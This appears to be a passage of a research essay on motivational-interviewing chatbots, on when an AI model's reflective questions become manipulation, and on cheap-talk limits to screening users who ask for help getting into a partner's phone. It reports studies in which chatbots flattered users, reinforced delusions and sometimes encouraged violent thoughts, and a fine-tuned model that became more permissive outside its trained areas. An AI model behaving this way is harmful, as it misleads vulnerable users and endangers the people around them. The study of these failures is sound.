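The group later replaced the script with GPT-4o, which ran the whole conversation. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, tested this version on 106 smokers. Average confidence rose by 1.7 points, from 2.8 before the conversation to 4.5 a week later. The importance that people attached to quitting rose by 0.5, and their readiness rose by 0.3, which was not statistically significant.

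This study had no control group either, and the way it chose participants makes one especially necessary. The researchers kept mainly smokers whose confidence was 5 or lower. Some people give a low score because they are having a bad day, and they tend to give a higher one the next time. This effect, called regression to the mean, would raise confidence more than importance or readiness, because the researchers had selected for low confidence. Confidence did rise more in both Toronto studies.

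It probably isn't the whole explanation. In the later study, confidence had already reached 4.6 by the end of the conversation, which typically took 19 minutes, and a bad day seldom ends that quickly. But the participants had just been paid to talk about quitting and may have felt they ought to sound more hopeful.

Confidence is also a poor measure for the phone case. Many smokers want to stop but doubt that they can, so greater confidence could help them. The ambivalent user needs no special ability to leave the phone alone, but lacks a settled wish to do so. Readiness and importance are more relevant to that problem, and they changed least.

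### Trials with a comparison outside the chat

Three trials compared an MI chatbot with ordinary information or care. In *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), 177 adults in Hong Kong reluctant to have COVID-19 vaccines received either five weekly lessons with an MI chatbot or weekly links to government websites. The chatbot had no detectable effect on vaccine hesitancy, the main outcome.

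Straight afterwards, people in the chatbot group felt readier to be vaccinated, at 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 compared with 3.1 in the other group. After three months the difference was no longer significant, and after six it had almost disappeared. More than three quarters of the participants had already had three doses, and some said that the danger had passed, so many saw no decision left to make when the chatbot raised the subject.

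*Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* found a clearer effect among 180 American parents who were hesitant about the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine. Half of them read about the vaccine and then had an MI conversation with a language model. The other half read and chatted about car seats. Afterwards, intention to vaccinate was about one point higher in the first group than in the second on a seven-point scale. Since the control group learned nothing about vaccines, the reading could have produced some or all of the difference. The researchers did not measure whether the children were vaccinated.

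The best evidence that an MI chatbot can change behaviour comes from primary care. *Motivational interviewing chatbot improves lifestyle in primary healthcare settings* (2026) reports a trial at three Hong Kong clinics with 627 adults aged 45 to 75 who had, or were at risk of, high blood pressure or diabetes. Half used a chatbot for 12 weeks alongside their usual care. Compared with the others, they added physical activity equal to more than two hours of brisk walking a week and ate about a quarter of a portion more fruit and vegetables a day. The effects lasted until the nine-month follow-up.

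Participants knew which group they were in, and the main analysis covered only 460 of them. People who used the chatbot as intended improved more, which may mean that using it more helps more, or that conscientious people are more likely both to finish a programme and to go for walks. The control group received only usual care, so reminders or encouragement from a chatbot that didn't use MI might have worked as well. Even so, the trial recorded what people did over several months. Its participants had a health problem or were at risk of one and were trying to add a good habit, and none of them had asked the chatbot for help in doing something harmful.

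### MI techniques inside a refusal

An assistant would usually have to combine MI with a refusal, but none of the counselling chatbots had to refuse anything. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tried this combination, with refusals meant to draw on MI, methods for helping people in a crisis and other brief forms of counselling.

The researchers collected 8,019 harmful prompts from existing safety tests, in five areas: suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. They paired each prompt with one of only 14 model refusals, which they had written by hand. Each refusal declines the request in a supportive tone, offers a short exercise or thought that might calm the person or help them reflect, names somewhere to get help, and closes with a few kind words.

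The researchers then made two versions of an open model, Qwen 3.5 27B. They gave one a long instruction describing the method and fine-tuned the other, which means they trained it further on the collected examples. A larger model judged the replies to 500 prompts.

| What the judge looked for | Ordinary instruction | PsychoSafe instruction | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90.6% | 96.0% | 100% |
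| Used a psychological method (1–5) | 3.38 | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Named outside help | 64.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| Relevant to the request (1–5) | 3.90 | 4.52 | 3.37 |
| Overall score (0–100) | 71.85 | 92.03 | 82.7 |

The rise from 71.85 to 92.03 shows that the model followed its instruction to include a psychological method and a source of help. Half of the overall score depends on whether it included them. The judge agreed moderately well with two human raters, but they checked only 50 replies. Barmina and colleagues state that their scores are not evidence that anyone became safer. No users took part, and every test was a single reply, so the model never had to respond to what a person said next.

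The fine-tuned model often recited a general crisis reply that ignored the person's situation. It sometimes mistook a victim or witness for the person planning the harm and invited them to reflect on their morals. An assistant that made this mistake with an abuse survivor who asked how a partner was tracking their phone would be treating the survivor as the stalker.

Supportive language also did not make the model reliably better at deciding what to refuse. On a separate test that pairs harmless prompts with similarly worded dangerous ones, the original model refused 59% of the dangerous prompts and the fine-tuned model refused 17%. The fine-tuned model had learned to refuse in the five areas but had become more permissive outside them, where most requests to get into a partner's phone would fall. With the PsychoSafe instruction, the original model refused 78.5% of the dangerous prompts,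 but it also refused 24% of the harmless ones, up from 13.2%.

### The argument for using MI in an assistant

The case for carrying MI over to borderline requests can be set out as follows:

1. MI makes ambivalent people less likely to do something harmful.
2. An assistant can practise MI well enough.
3. The user is ambivalent about the act.
4. The user accepts a conversation about whether to go ahead.
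5. The user stays for several turns.
6. The user is not merely after the means.
7. So an assistant that uses MI will make the user less likely to do the harmful act.

The trials with counsellors give modest support to MI. It probably works better than no treatment for a while, at least for drinking and drug use, but it is doubtful that it works better than advice. Among people who harm others, it has improved attendance more than it has reduced violence.

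An assistant's skill is a smaller worry. Ali and colleagues used a model to code their transcripts and found that 98% of the chatbot's remarks were consistent with MI, compared with 92% in a collection of good human demonstrations. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (2026) reports that, by an expert's coding, a chatbot called Aimi kept to the method about as well as a newly trained human coach. Change talk made up a median of 91% of relevant statements by Aimi's clients, compared with 73% for the coach's. But Aimi's clients were 18 volunteers pretending to be inactive, two thirds of whom already got the recommended amount of exercise, so they could easily produce good reasons for a change they didn't have to make.

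#### Is the user ambivalent?

Researchers can make sure that the people in a trial are ambivalent. In their 2023 study, Brown and colleagues in Toronto left out 168 of the 517 smokers who completed both parts, mostly because those smokers were already confident that they could quit. The MMR trial took only parents who were not fully decided in favour of the vaccine.

An assistant can't screen its users like this. Of the three people who might send the phone message, only one is ambivalent. Someone who has permission has no behaviour to change, so a conversation about their reasons for looking would seem irrelevant to them. The assistant might learn which person it is talking to by asking an open question, but it would then be using the question to understand the user and not yet to practise MI.

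The ambivalence may also not last as long as a smoker's. A smoker who has been in two minds about quitting for ten years can think about it again next week, but someone who suspects an affair may waver over searching their partner's phone for only an evening before a chance to do it comes up.

#### Does the user accept the conversation?

Everyone in the chatbot trials knew what the conversation would be about and had agreed to it. The Toronto chatbot asked again whether the person wanted to talk about smoking, and ended the conversation if they did not. Some of Meyer and Elsweiler's participants still resented getting questions when they wanted answers, even though nobody had refused them anything.

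Motivational interviewing doesn't always require voluntary agreement. Men ordered by a court to attend a programme seldom want to be there, and most people in the studies Magill and colleagues pooled were not seeking treatment. But a court can punish a man for leaving, and a counsellor can at least expect a client to stay for the hour, whereas an AI assistant's user can leave just by closing a window.

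Like a counsellor using motivational interviewing (MI), an assistant could find out whether a user wants to discuss their motives by asking, "Would it help to talk about what has made you suspicious?" If the user says no or ignores the question, they have not agreed to that conversation, and further questions about their motives would no longer be MI.

#### Does the user stay?

Payment kept many people talking in these trials. Ali and colleagues paid £5.50 for the main session, and Meyer and Elsweiler paid €4 for a conversation in which participants had to rate nearly every generated reply. Even so, 100 of the 654 smokers who started one of the 2023 Toronto conversations withdrew before the end, and He and colleagues excluded 58 of 287 people because they did not finish the chatbot sessions and questionnaires.

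Far fewer people may engage when they are not paid. Almost everyone who saw the reThink chatbot on Pornhub ignored it. An assistant should do better, because a person who sends the phone message has chosen to talk to it, while the Pornhub users had not chosen to talk to anything. The size of the difference is unknown, because the published trials do not include people who came for one thing and were offered a conversation about another.

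Even a short exchange might do some good, since the five questions that ended with "Thank you" took little skill to ask and produced most of the gain in confidence. But those smokers answered all five questions, and an assistant may get an answer to only one.

#### Does the user want more than the means?

A smoker who talks to MIBot already has cigarettes. The chatbot can't supply or withhold them, so the smoker has no reason to argue with it, deceive it or say whatever will get a particular reply. A user who wants to get into someone else's phone has reason to do all three. If the assistant seems to be growing more willing to help, "You're right, I should talk to them first" may be change talk, but a determined user will also say it just to get the method.

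If the assistant withholds the requested method throughout, it removes most of the user's incentive to pretend, but the trials did not study this kind of conversation. The user has just been refused, may be irritated, and can look for the method elsewhere while the assistant is still asking how they feel. A counsellor would at least have a client who came for counselling. PsychoSafe combined a refusal and a counselling method in the same reply, but no users read the replies in its tests. In the trials that did have users, none had just been refused a request.

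## When a reflective question becomes manipulation

An assistant that declines to help someone get into a partner's phone and then asks what they hope to learn usually has a view about what they should do. So does a counsellor who uses motivational interviewing (MI) with a heavy drinker. A warning makes that view plain, but a question can lead people towards it without their noticing. Some critics of MI think this can amount to manipulation, and the same criticism could apply to an assistant that borrows the method.

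### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people good reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable choice, but they disagree about how to define it. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the main accounts and the difficult cases for each.

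One account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. This leaves out most guilt trips, because someone who gives in to one has usually thought about it first. But counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would include too much, such as a graphic picture of the dangers of smoking, a smart suit at a job interview or an appeal to the Golden Rule. "How would you like it if someone went through your phone?" is a Golden Rule appeal, and it would be odd to call it manipulative just because it asks the user to imagine how something feels.

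Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. The trick may produce a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or draw attention to something that hardly matters. Iago manipulates Othello in this way. Emotional blackmail is the difficult case for this view, because a man who says he will sulk for a week if his wife goes out may be telling the truth.

Emotional blackmail fits better with the view that manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. In 1986 Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms. But this view doesn't cover all manipulation, since Iago manipulates Othello without pressure when he drops a handkerchief where it will mislead him.

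Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is a counterexample, because most people would call this manipulation even though the parent knows what is going on. A defender of the definition could reply that a parent who sees the pressure and gives in has simply acted on a bad reason, but this gives up part of the ordinary meaning of "manipulation".

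Some philosophers doubt that any definition could cover all these cases. Anne Barnhill has suggested that, for many practical purposes, people should instead identify the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. The complaint about an assistant's question is fairly specific.

### The charge against the question

The complaint can be set out as an argument:

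1. The assistant has already decided what the user should conclude.
2. It hides this behind a question.
3. The user would object if they knew.
4. So the question manipulates the user.

The first premise is often true, but it is equally true of other replies. Refusing to explain how to get past the lock discourages the user from looking through the phone, and so does warning that the partner may find out. Refusals and warnings steer openly, however, so the user can notice the influence and resist it. The fact that every reply steers people somehow doesn't excuse deliberately steering them in a hidden way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that excuse with the example of a man on a crowded train who can't help bumping into people, and who uses this as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door.

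The assistant may also have decided less than the premise implies. It can have decided not to help with the phone and still have no view on whether the user should confront the partner, wait or leave. It also may not decide anything in the way a person does. Some philosophers would say that software without intentions can manipulate people only in a loose sense. But Michael Klenk argues that manipulation requires only a disregard for whether one's method shows people real reasons. On his view, a company that trained a model to ask whatever question changed behaviour most could be responsible for manipulation without intending it.

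Whether the second premise is true depends on what the assistant says before the question. An assistant that says "I won't help with getting into the phone. What do you hope that looking would settle for you?" states its position first, so it hides little from the user. If it asks only the question, the user has to guess whether it will help. Openness may make the question less effective, because Williams, Fitzsimons and Block found that questions about behaviour had less effect on people who had learned that such questions can persuade.

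As for the third premise, a controlling partner would object to anything that stood in the way, so an objection alone is weak evidence of manipulation. It is stronger evidence if the user feels tricked by the method rather than merely opposed. An assistant can guard against this by giving its reason: "I'm asking because I think you might regret this." If the question would work only while the assistant hid this reason, the charge of manipulation is probably fair. Anthropic's constitution gives Claude a similar rule of thumb, that influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing is a sign that something has gone wrong.

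### How the inventors of MI answer the charge

MI counsellors are easier to criticise because they steer clients deliberately. According to *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a 2026 review of MI in veterinary practice, the central ethical question is how consciously they do this and for what purpose.

In *Understanding motivational interviewing*, Miller saw no conflict between motivational interviewing (MI) and a client's autonomy, because change talk consists of the client's own reasons and ideas. He and Rollnick have also argued that MI cannot work unless the change fits the client's own goals or values. In *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, Black and Forsberg (2020) found this implausible. An ambivalent person says things on both sides, some only in passing. A counsellor who keeps returning to remarks on one side, whether or not they reflect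 what the client most values, may play down good reasons on the other.

Miller himself has described how this could happen. In *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing* (2012), he said that people who argue for a position on something that matters to them, without obvious coercion, are likely to move towards it. Supporters of motivational interviewing (MI) can reply that it often fails even with skilled counsellors, as one would expect if it relied on motives that people already had. But *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care*, an ethical analysis, points out that MI can manipulate some people even if it fails to manipulate others. In Magill and colleagues' pooled studies, the amount of change talk was unrelated to later behaviour, so any manipulation by this route is probably weak on average. It could still wrong the person, since trying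 to manipulate someone is objectionable even when it fails.

Miller's 2012 paper is mainly about when a counsellor should steer at all. He would not steer someone deciding whether to have children, but he would steer a man who injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine. He is also inclined to steer a drunk driver, because other people are in danger. His last example is a sex offender contemplating new victims.

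To decide such cases, he recommends a test from Terri Moyers, another MI specialist. The counsellor imagines a waitress who works ten hours a day on her feet and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, and asks whether she would accept the counsellor having no opinion about what this client does. The test works well for drunk driving but less well where the public is intolerant, because the waitress might also want counsellors to steer people on matters that are none of her business.

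When neutrality is right, Miller advises giving equal attention to the pros and cons. This takes deliberate effort, because counsellors can favour one side without knowing it. Carl Rogers, who developed client-centred counselling, denied responding selectively to what clients said, but a 1966 analysis of his sessions found that he did.

The phone request involves both kinds of decision. Opening the phone without permission would wrong the partner, so an assistant has reason to steer the user away from it. Whether to end the relationship is for the user to decide, and questions about that should give equal weight to staying and leaving.

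Miller and Rollnick, as Black and Forsberg report, consider it unethical to use MI to serve the counsellor's own interests, for example to sell a product, fill beds in a private clinic or obtain consent to research. This rule is awkward for an AI company, which may gain when users keep talking and when its product stays out of the news. Asking a question to prolong the conversation would break the rule, but a question meant to protect the partner may also protect the company's reputation. One way to separate the motives is to ask whether the company would still want the assistant to ask the question if nobody could trace the harm back to the company.

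A counsellor who isn't acting from self-interest can still be mistaken about what is good for a client. Following the client's wishes doesn't remove the problem either. Black and Forsberg imagine a bookmaker who uses motivational interviewing (MI) to encourage a thrill-seeker to place risky bets. The client wants the excitement, but the method still seems wrong. They conclude that practitioners have to accept some risk of manipulation and discuss frankly which benefits justify it. They also note that MI may still be ethically better than the alternatives, which need examining too.

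### A test for a single question

Barnhill's approach suggests turning the complaints into conditions that a question must meet:

1. **Purpose:** the assistant could say why it is asking, and the question would still make sense.
2. **Openness:** some answers would change what the assistant says next.
3. **True premises:** the question assumes nothing false or unsupported about the user's situation.
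4. **Freedom to decline:** the user can ignore the question without penalty or shame.
5. **No pretence:** the assistant doesn't appear to be working on a request that it has decided to refuse.

The first condition deals with hidden influence, the second with disregard for the user's reasons, the third and fifth with trickery, and the fourth with pressure. If the user answers "I just want to stop lying awake", an open assistant talks about that, even though it had expected to talk about privacy. It can be open without being ready to hand over the method.

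Here are the results for four versions of a question about the phone. In all four, the assistant has decided not to explain how to get into the phone.

| What the assistant asks | Purpose | Openness | True premises | Freedom to decline | No pretence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I won't help with getting into the phone. What do you hope that looking would settle for you? You needn't answer." | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
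| "I won't help with that. Since nearly everyone who looks regrets it, how will you feel afterwards?" | Pass | Doubtful | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| "I won't help with that. Do you really want to be someone who spies on the person they love?" | Pass | Fail | Fail if the user has permission | Fail | Pass |
| "So that I can suggest the right method, what makes you think your partner is unfaithful?" | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

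The first version could still annoy people or have no effect, since the test is only about whether the question treats them fairly. The second relies on an invented statistic. Without the claim about nearly everyone, it would be an ordinary question about regret.

The third version is open about the assistant's disapproval, so someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden would not call it manipulative. It fails because it uses shame to pressure the user. A user who declines to answer seems to be admitting something, and the only comfortable answer is no. It also accuses the person of spying even if they have permission.

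The fourth version is the worst, although it sounds the friendliest. The assistant may listen carefully to the answer, but the user answers in exchange for help that the assistant won't give. The assistant couldn't explain the purpose of its question without revealing the trick. The fifth condition also rules out partial help presented as full help. The chatbot that pretended to reveal its disapproval by accident would fail the first condition, because it revealed it deliberately.

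Testing each question separately can miss manipulation that builds up over a conversation. "What else bothers you about looking?" passes if the user is free to say "nothing". But if every later question also asks about the drawbacks, the user gets a one-sided picture even though each question was fair. Black and Forsberg raise this worry about motivational interviewing. If the assistant states its position at the start, the user can allow for its bias. Summaries that include the user's reasons for and against also keep both in view.

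A question that fails the test isn't always wrong, since few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong on balance. The Encyclopedia's example is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Even then, many would say that an honest approach would be better if one were available. In the phone example, an assistant nearly always has an honest approach available, because it can withhold the method and say so. Misleading the user as well would need further justification.

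### Steering competent adults

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. A question about the partner's privacy isn't paternalistic, because it is meant to protect someone else. "Would you regret looking?" comes closer to paternalism because it concerns the user's own welfare, and a competent adult may fairly reply that their regrets are their own business.

Black and Forsberg describe a cancer specialist trained in MI who believes, correctly, that another round of chemotherapy would be best for a patient who doesn't want it. Using MI to obtain consent would be paternalistic. MI's values include compassion and respect for autonomy, which conflict here, so the doctor can't use them to decide what to do. Black and Forsberg are more willing to let a counsellor steer a client when other people are at risk. They would allow a counsellor to use MI to encourage a client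 with HIV to tell sexual partners about the risk of transmission, even if the client would prefer not to. The phone's owner deserves similar consideration, although the possible harm is different.

Influence can be manipulative even when the motive is kind. Massimo Renzo argues that someone who manipulates you towards your own goal still fails to treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue it. The Encyclopedia considers a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision may be right to do so on balance, but helping her honestly would seem better. Sarah Buss, however, argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices, and that much of it is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship.

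Saying too little can also be a fault. Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as one extreme, the other being the person who never offers useful advice, or who lets a drunken guest drive home. Alberts (2024), in *Designing Social Actors*, writes that conversational software can seem patronising when it is too helpful.

An assistant can avoid both extremes fairly well by asking once and accepting the answer. If the user says "I've thought about it", further questions about their motives would be nagging. The assistant should then do the task if the act is lawful and mainly affects the user, as with the angry email in OpenAI's Model Spec. If the act would harm someone else, the assistant can keep refusing without asking more questions.

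### When very many people get the same question

A counsellor who steers clients too far in one direction affects a few dozen people, and another counsellor may steer the other way. An assistant can ask everyone who sends a similar request the same question. If a million people received the question and it changed the decisions of one in a hundred, it would change 10,000 decisions, all in the direction one company chose. Anthropic's constitution states that because copies of a model share the same weights, their choices are closely correlated and their mistakes add up.

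The company may also overestimate how many people share its moral view. In Pew's survey, a sizeable minority of American adults did not condemn secretly looking through a partner's phone. That is a reason to leave the user room to disagree, though the partner still has a claim to privacy.

With so many users, an AI company could also easily find out which wording works by comparing dozens of questions in a large trial like Twitter's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries variations of an interface and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour. Such a system could settle on methods that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. If a company kept whichever question made the most users say they would leave the phone alone, it might end up with the one that shamed them most effectively. To avoid this, the company would have to reject questions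 that failed the test before comparing the rest.

An advantage of using an assistant at scale is that outsiders can check its questions, whereas few people ever learn what a counsellor says in private. A company can publish the questions it trains its assistant to ask and the reasons for them, and anyone can send the phone message and see how the assistant responds.

### Should an assistant be a Socrates?

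Some philosophers want AI to question people about their moral decisions. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers argued for this in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), in response to proposals for systems that would tell people what they ought to do. One such proposal, by Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, was for an adviser that would apply the user's own principles. Being given a verdict doesn't make someone better at moral judgment, so Lara and Deckers proposed an assistant that would ask for evidence, press for clearer definitions and test whether an argument holds together, while leaving the judgment to the user.

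In the phone case, such an assistant might say, "You've told me that the secrecy hurts most. Would you tell your partner that you had looked?" This draws on something the user has said and leaves them to decide whether looking in secret would conflict with it. People in Danry's experiment spotted bad logic better after a question than after an explanation, which gives the proposal some support, at least for the part about reasoning.

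One objection is that no questioner is neutral. An assistant chooses which inconsistency to raise, and it could just as easily have asked, "You say trust matters to you. Can you trust someone who won't explain those calls?" In the wider debate, Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels proposed in 2023 that users talk with several AI conversation partners, each trained in a different moral tradition, so that they would hear more than one point of view. This would make any single questioner's bias easier to see, but somebody would still have to choose the traditions.

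In 2022, Yuxin Liu and colleagues argued that designers of artificial moral advisers wrongly assume people have a fixed set of values, and that people may not respond to moral advice as the designers expect. Users could also respond to questions in unexpected ways. For example, a user who has already decided to look may use Socratic questioning to practise defending the decision.

The case for a Socratic assistant is strongest when people have asked for one. They know what the questions are for and can stop when they like, so the charge of manipulation mostly doesn't apply. The sender of the phone message hasn't asked for one, so an assistant should offer a Socratic discussion rather than just start one.

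### Reflection that only agrees

An assistant that tries hard not to steer users can fail in the opposite way, by reinforcing the views they already hold. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which this seems to have happened. They collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. An AI model labelled each message using a list of 28 features.

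On average across the 19 people, 36.3% of the chatbots' messages contained a reflective summary, which restated what the user had said to show understanding. Positive affirmation appeared in 65% of messages, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. The figure for summaries is unreliable because, when the researchers checked a sample, they agreed with only three of the model's nine "reflective summary" labels, compared with 15 of 18 for affirmation.

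Restating what someone has said is ordinary good listening, and the label covered only summaries that added nothing substantial. As they read, the researchers noticed a separate, worrying pattern. Chatbots often rephrased a user's idea, extended it, approved of it, and told the user that they were unique and their idea had grand implications. When one user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might be evidence against its sentience, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

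Moore and colleagues also looked at 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others. By the model's labels, the chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings in about 60% of cases, encouraged the violent thoughts in a third and discouraged violence in a sixth. The figure for encouragement is doubtful, because the researchers checked ten of the messages labelled as encouraging violence and confirmed only three. Still, the low rate of discouragement suggests that a chatbot can respond warmly to a user's feelings without challenging their violent thoughts.

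The 19 people took part because something had gone wrong, and where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, now an old model. The study therefore can't show how common the pattern is. It also can't show that the chatbots' replies caused the delusions, because people with strong convictions may also draw more agreement from a chatbot. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, an overly agreeable AI left people less willing to repair a conflict, which is better evidence that agreement can do harm.

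Kim (2026), in *When Good Design Becomes the Problem*, a commentary on the study, suggests that the timing of a reflection matters as well as its content, since a therapist waits after reflecting while a chatbot reflects again. Kim also suspects that a neat summary can cut short a person's useful effort to find their own words, although no existing measure captures this.

If the sender of the phone message mentions that their partner now takes calls outside, an assistant could reply, "You've noticed a pattern of secrecy, and your instincts are telling you something is wrong." The user mentioned only the calls, so the assistant has added the pattern, the secrecy and the trustworthy instincts, which a controlling partner could take as permission. The assistant could instead say, "They've started taking calls outside, and you don't know why." This keeps to what the user knows and allows that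 the calls may have nothing to do with an affair.

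## Why questions fail against determined misuse

A controlling person who wants to get into their partner's phone can lie in answer to any question an assistant asks. If the assistant asks "Is this a phone the two of you share?", it's obvious that "yes" will get the help, so the assistant learns almost nothing from that answer about who it is talking to.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. Such statements can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when, using the example of Sally, who is applying to a company called Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job that suits able people and an undemanding one that suits less able people, and it thinks Sally is equally likely to be either kind of person.

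If Sally would be bored by a job that was too easy and miserable in one that was too hard, she will tell the truth about her ability and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. With Farrell and Rabin's payoffs, Rayco does best to give her the undemanding job whatever she says. If Sally is able, she loses a job she would have done well, only because a less able applicant would have said the same thing. The person who has permission to open the phone has the same problem, because they can't prove that their true answer, "Yes, we share it", is true.

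Many conversations fall between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed sender whose interests only partly match the receiver's. The sender gives rough information, in effect naming a range that contains the truth, and the messages become more informative as the two people's preferences become more similar. If the sender wants a yes whatever the truth is, nothing they say can be informative once both sides understand the situation (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*, Massachusetts Institute of Technology).

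A determined user wants the assistant to comply whatever the truth is. An ambivalent user has some interest in hearing a reason to stop, and so has some reason to answer a question frankly. Questions are therefore most informative with ambivalent users, who are also the most likely to be influenced by them.

Users have an incentive to lie about their motives, because AI models respond to the motives they state. Zheng and colleagues found that when a request sounded harmless, models often helped users who gave a good motive and refused, in various ways, those who gave a bad one.

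### How often people lie

People are more honest than this theory predicts. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries, in which participants could gain by lying. Typically, participants rolled a die in private and were paid according to the number they reported. On average, they gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, even when the stakes were 500 times as high. The researchers' own experiments suggested that people care both about being honest and about looking honest. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying* summarises another review, which covered 565 studies and found that 42% of men and 38% of women lied.

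The participants in these studies were ordinary volunteers who had not set out to hurt anyone. A question about permission would expose most determined users if they lied at the same rate, but they are likely to lie more often. They have already accepted doing something worse than lying, and many would not feel that they owed a chatbot the truth. Anyone who admits a harmful aim and gets a refusal also learns which answer to avoid.

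*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a scale and claims that people can withhold but can't fake at the other. It implies that a claim becomes more informative as lying becomes harder or riskier, which suggests a remedy. An assistant can't do much about that in a conversation, but a company could, for example by checking that a biologist works for a real laboratory before giving that person's account fuller answers. It would be hard to run such a check on an agreement between two partners about a phone.

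### What an answer can still reveal

An assistant can usually believe someone who admits a harmful aim, because hardly anyone gains by inventing one. People sometimes admit such aims because they are angry or see nothing wrong with them. A controlling partner who is asked "What do you hope that looking would settle for you?" might reply, "Whether she's still seeing friends I told her to drop." An open question like this draws out such answers better than "Do you have permission?" because it doesn't reveal which answer will get help.

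An assistant learns much less when a sender admits nothing. Suppose 50 of 1,000 senders are determined to misuse the answer, and ten of them admit it. Of the other 990, 40 are determined, so the share has fallen only from 5% to about 4%.

Even a determined user will usually be honest about which kind of help they want. Wolitzky's notes include an example from the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and a customer will buy at most one. The customer can't trust the seller's praise of both, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller gains nothing by recommending the worse one. This honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Someone who wants to get into a phone will likewise be truthful about what kind of phone it is. Clarifying questions therefore get accurate details even from a determined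 user, which is dangerous because those details make the help more effective.

### When asking and then helping is worth the risk

Even if the answers reveal nothing, a question may dissuade some ambivalent users, and a short calculation shows how much difference that makes. Let L, A and D be the shares of users who are legitimate, ambivalent and determined. Let b be the benefit of helping one legitimate user, and let h be the harm added by helping one ambivalent or determined user, compared with not helping. The question dissuades a share q of the ambivalent users and none of the determined ones.

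If the assistant asks its question and then helps everyone who still wants help, the average benefit per request is L·b and the average harm is h·[A(1 − q) + D]. Refusing everyone brings neither. Asking and then helping therefore beats refusing only if:

L·b > h·[A(1 − q) + D]

Suppose that 80% of senders are legitimate (L = 0.80), 15% are ambivalent (A = 0.15) and 5% are determined to misuse the help (D = 0.05), and that a question dissuades 30% of the ambivalent users (q = 0.3). Out of 1,000 senders, 800 are legitimate. The question dissuades 45 of the 150 ambivalent users and none of the 50 determined ones, which leaves 155 people who may use the help to do harm. If b is the benefit of helping one legitimate user and h is the harm from helping one of those 155, helping is worthwhile only when 800b is greater than 155h, so h must be less than about 5.2 times b.

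Without the question, the limit would be 4, so the question changes the decision only when the harm is between 4 and 5.2 times the benefit. Below that range, the assistant could help without asking, and above it, the assistant should refuse even after asking. A question that dissuaded every ambivalent user would raise the limit to 16.

A q of 0.3 may be generous. Twitter's prompt led people to drop or soften roughly one reply in six, and with that value the limit is about 4.6. The mix of users matters too, as these invented examples show:

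| L | A | D | Limit on h without a question | Limit if q = 0.3 | Limit if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 4.0b | 5.2b | 16b |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 4.0b | 4.3b | 5.3b |
| 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 4.0b | 5.6b | 80b |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.0b | 1.2b | 2.5b |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 19b | 25b | 95b |

No wording will dissuade determined users, so their share of senders caps how much a question can help. When they make up 15% of senders, even a question that dissuades every ambivalent user raises the limit only from 4 to 5.3. When they make up 1%, the same question raises it far more, but one that dissuades only three in ten ambivalent users still does little. Nobody appears to have measured these shares for any borderline request.

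The calculation overstates the case for questions in some ways. It leaves out the annoyance they cause to legitimate users and the possibility that a question encourages some ambivalent people. It also assumes that determined users do no more harm than ambivalent ones. If they did three times as much, the limit on h, now defined as the harm from helping an ambivalent user, would fall from 5.2 to 3.1 times b in the main example. Finally, it treats the mix of senders as fixed, although people who want a method will go where they can get one. If 50 more determined users arrived for every 1,000 existing senders because the assistant was known to help after a question, the limit would fall from 5.2 to 3.9 times b.

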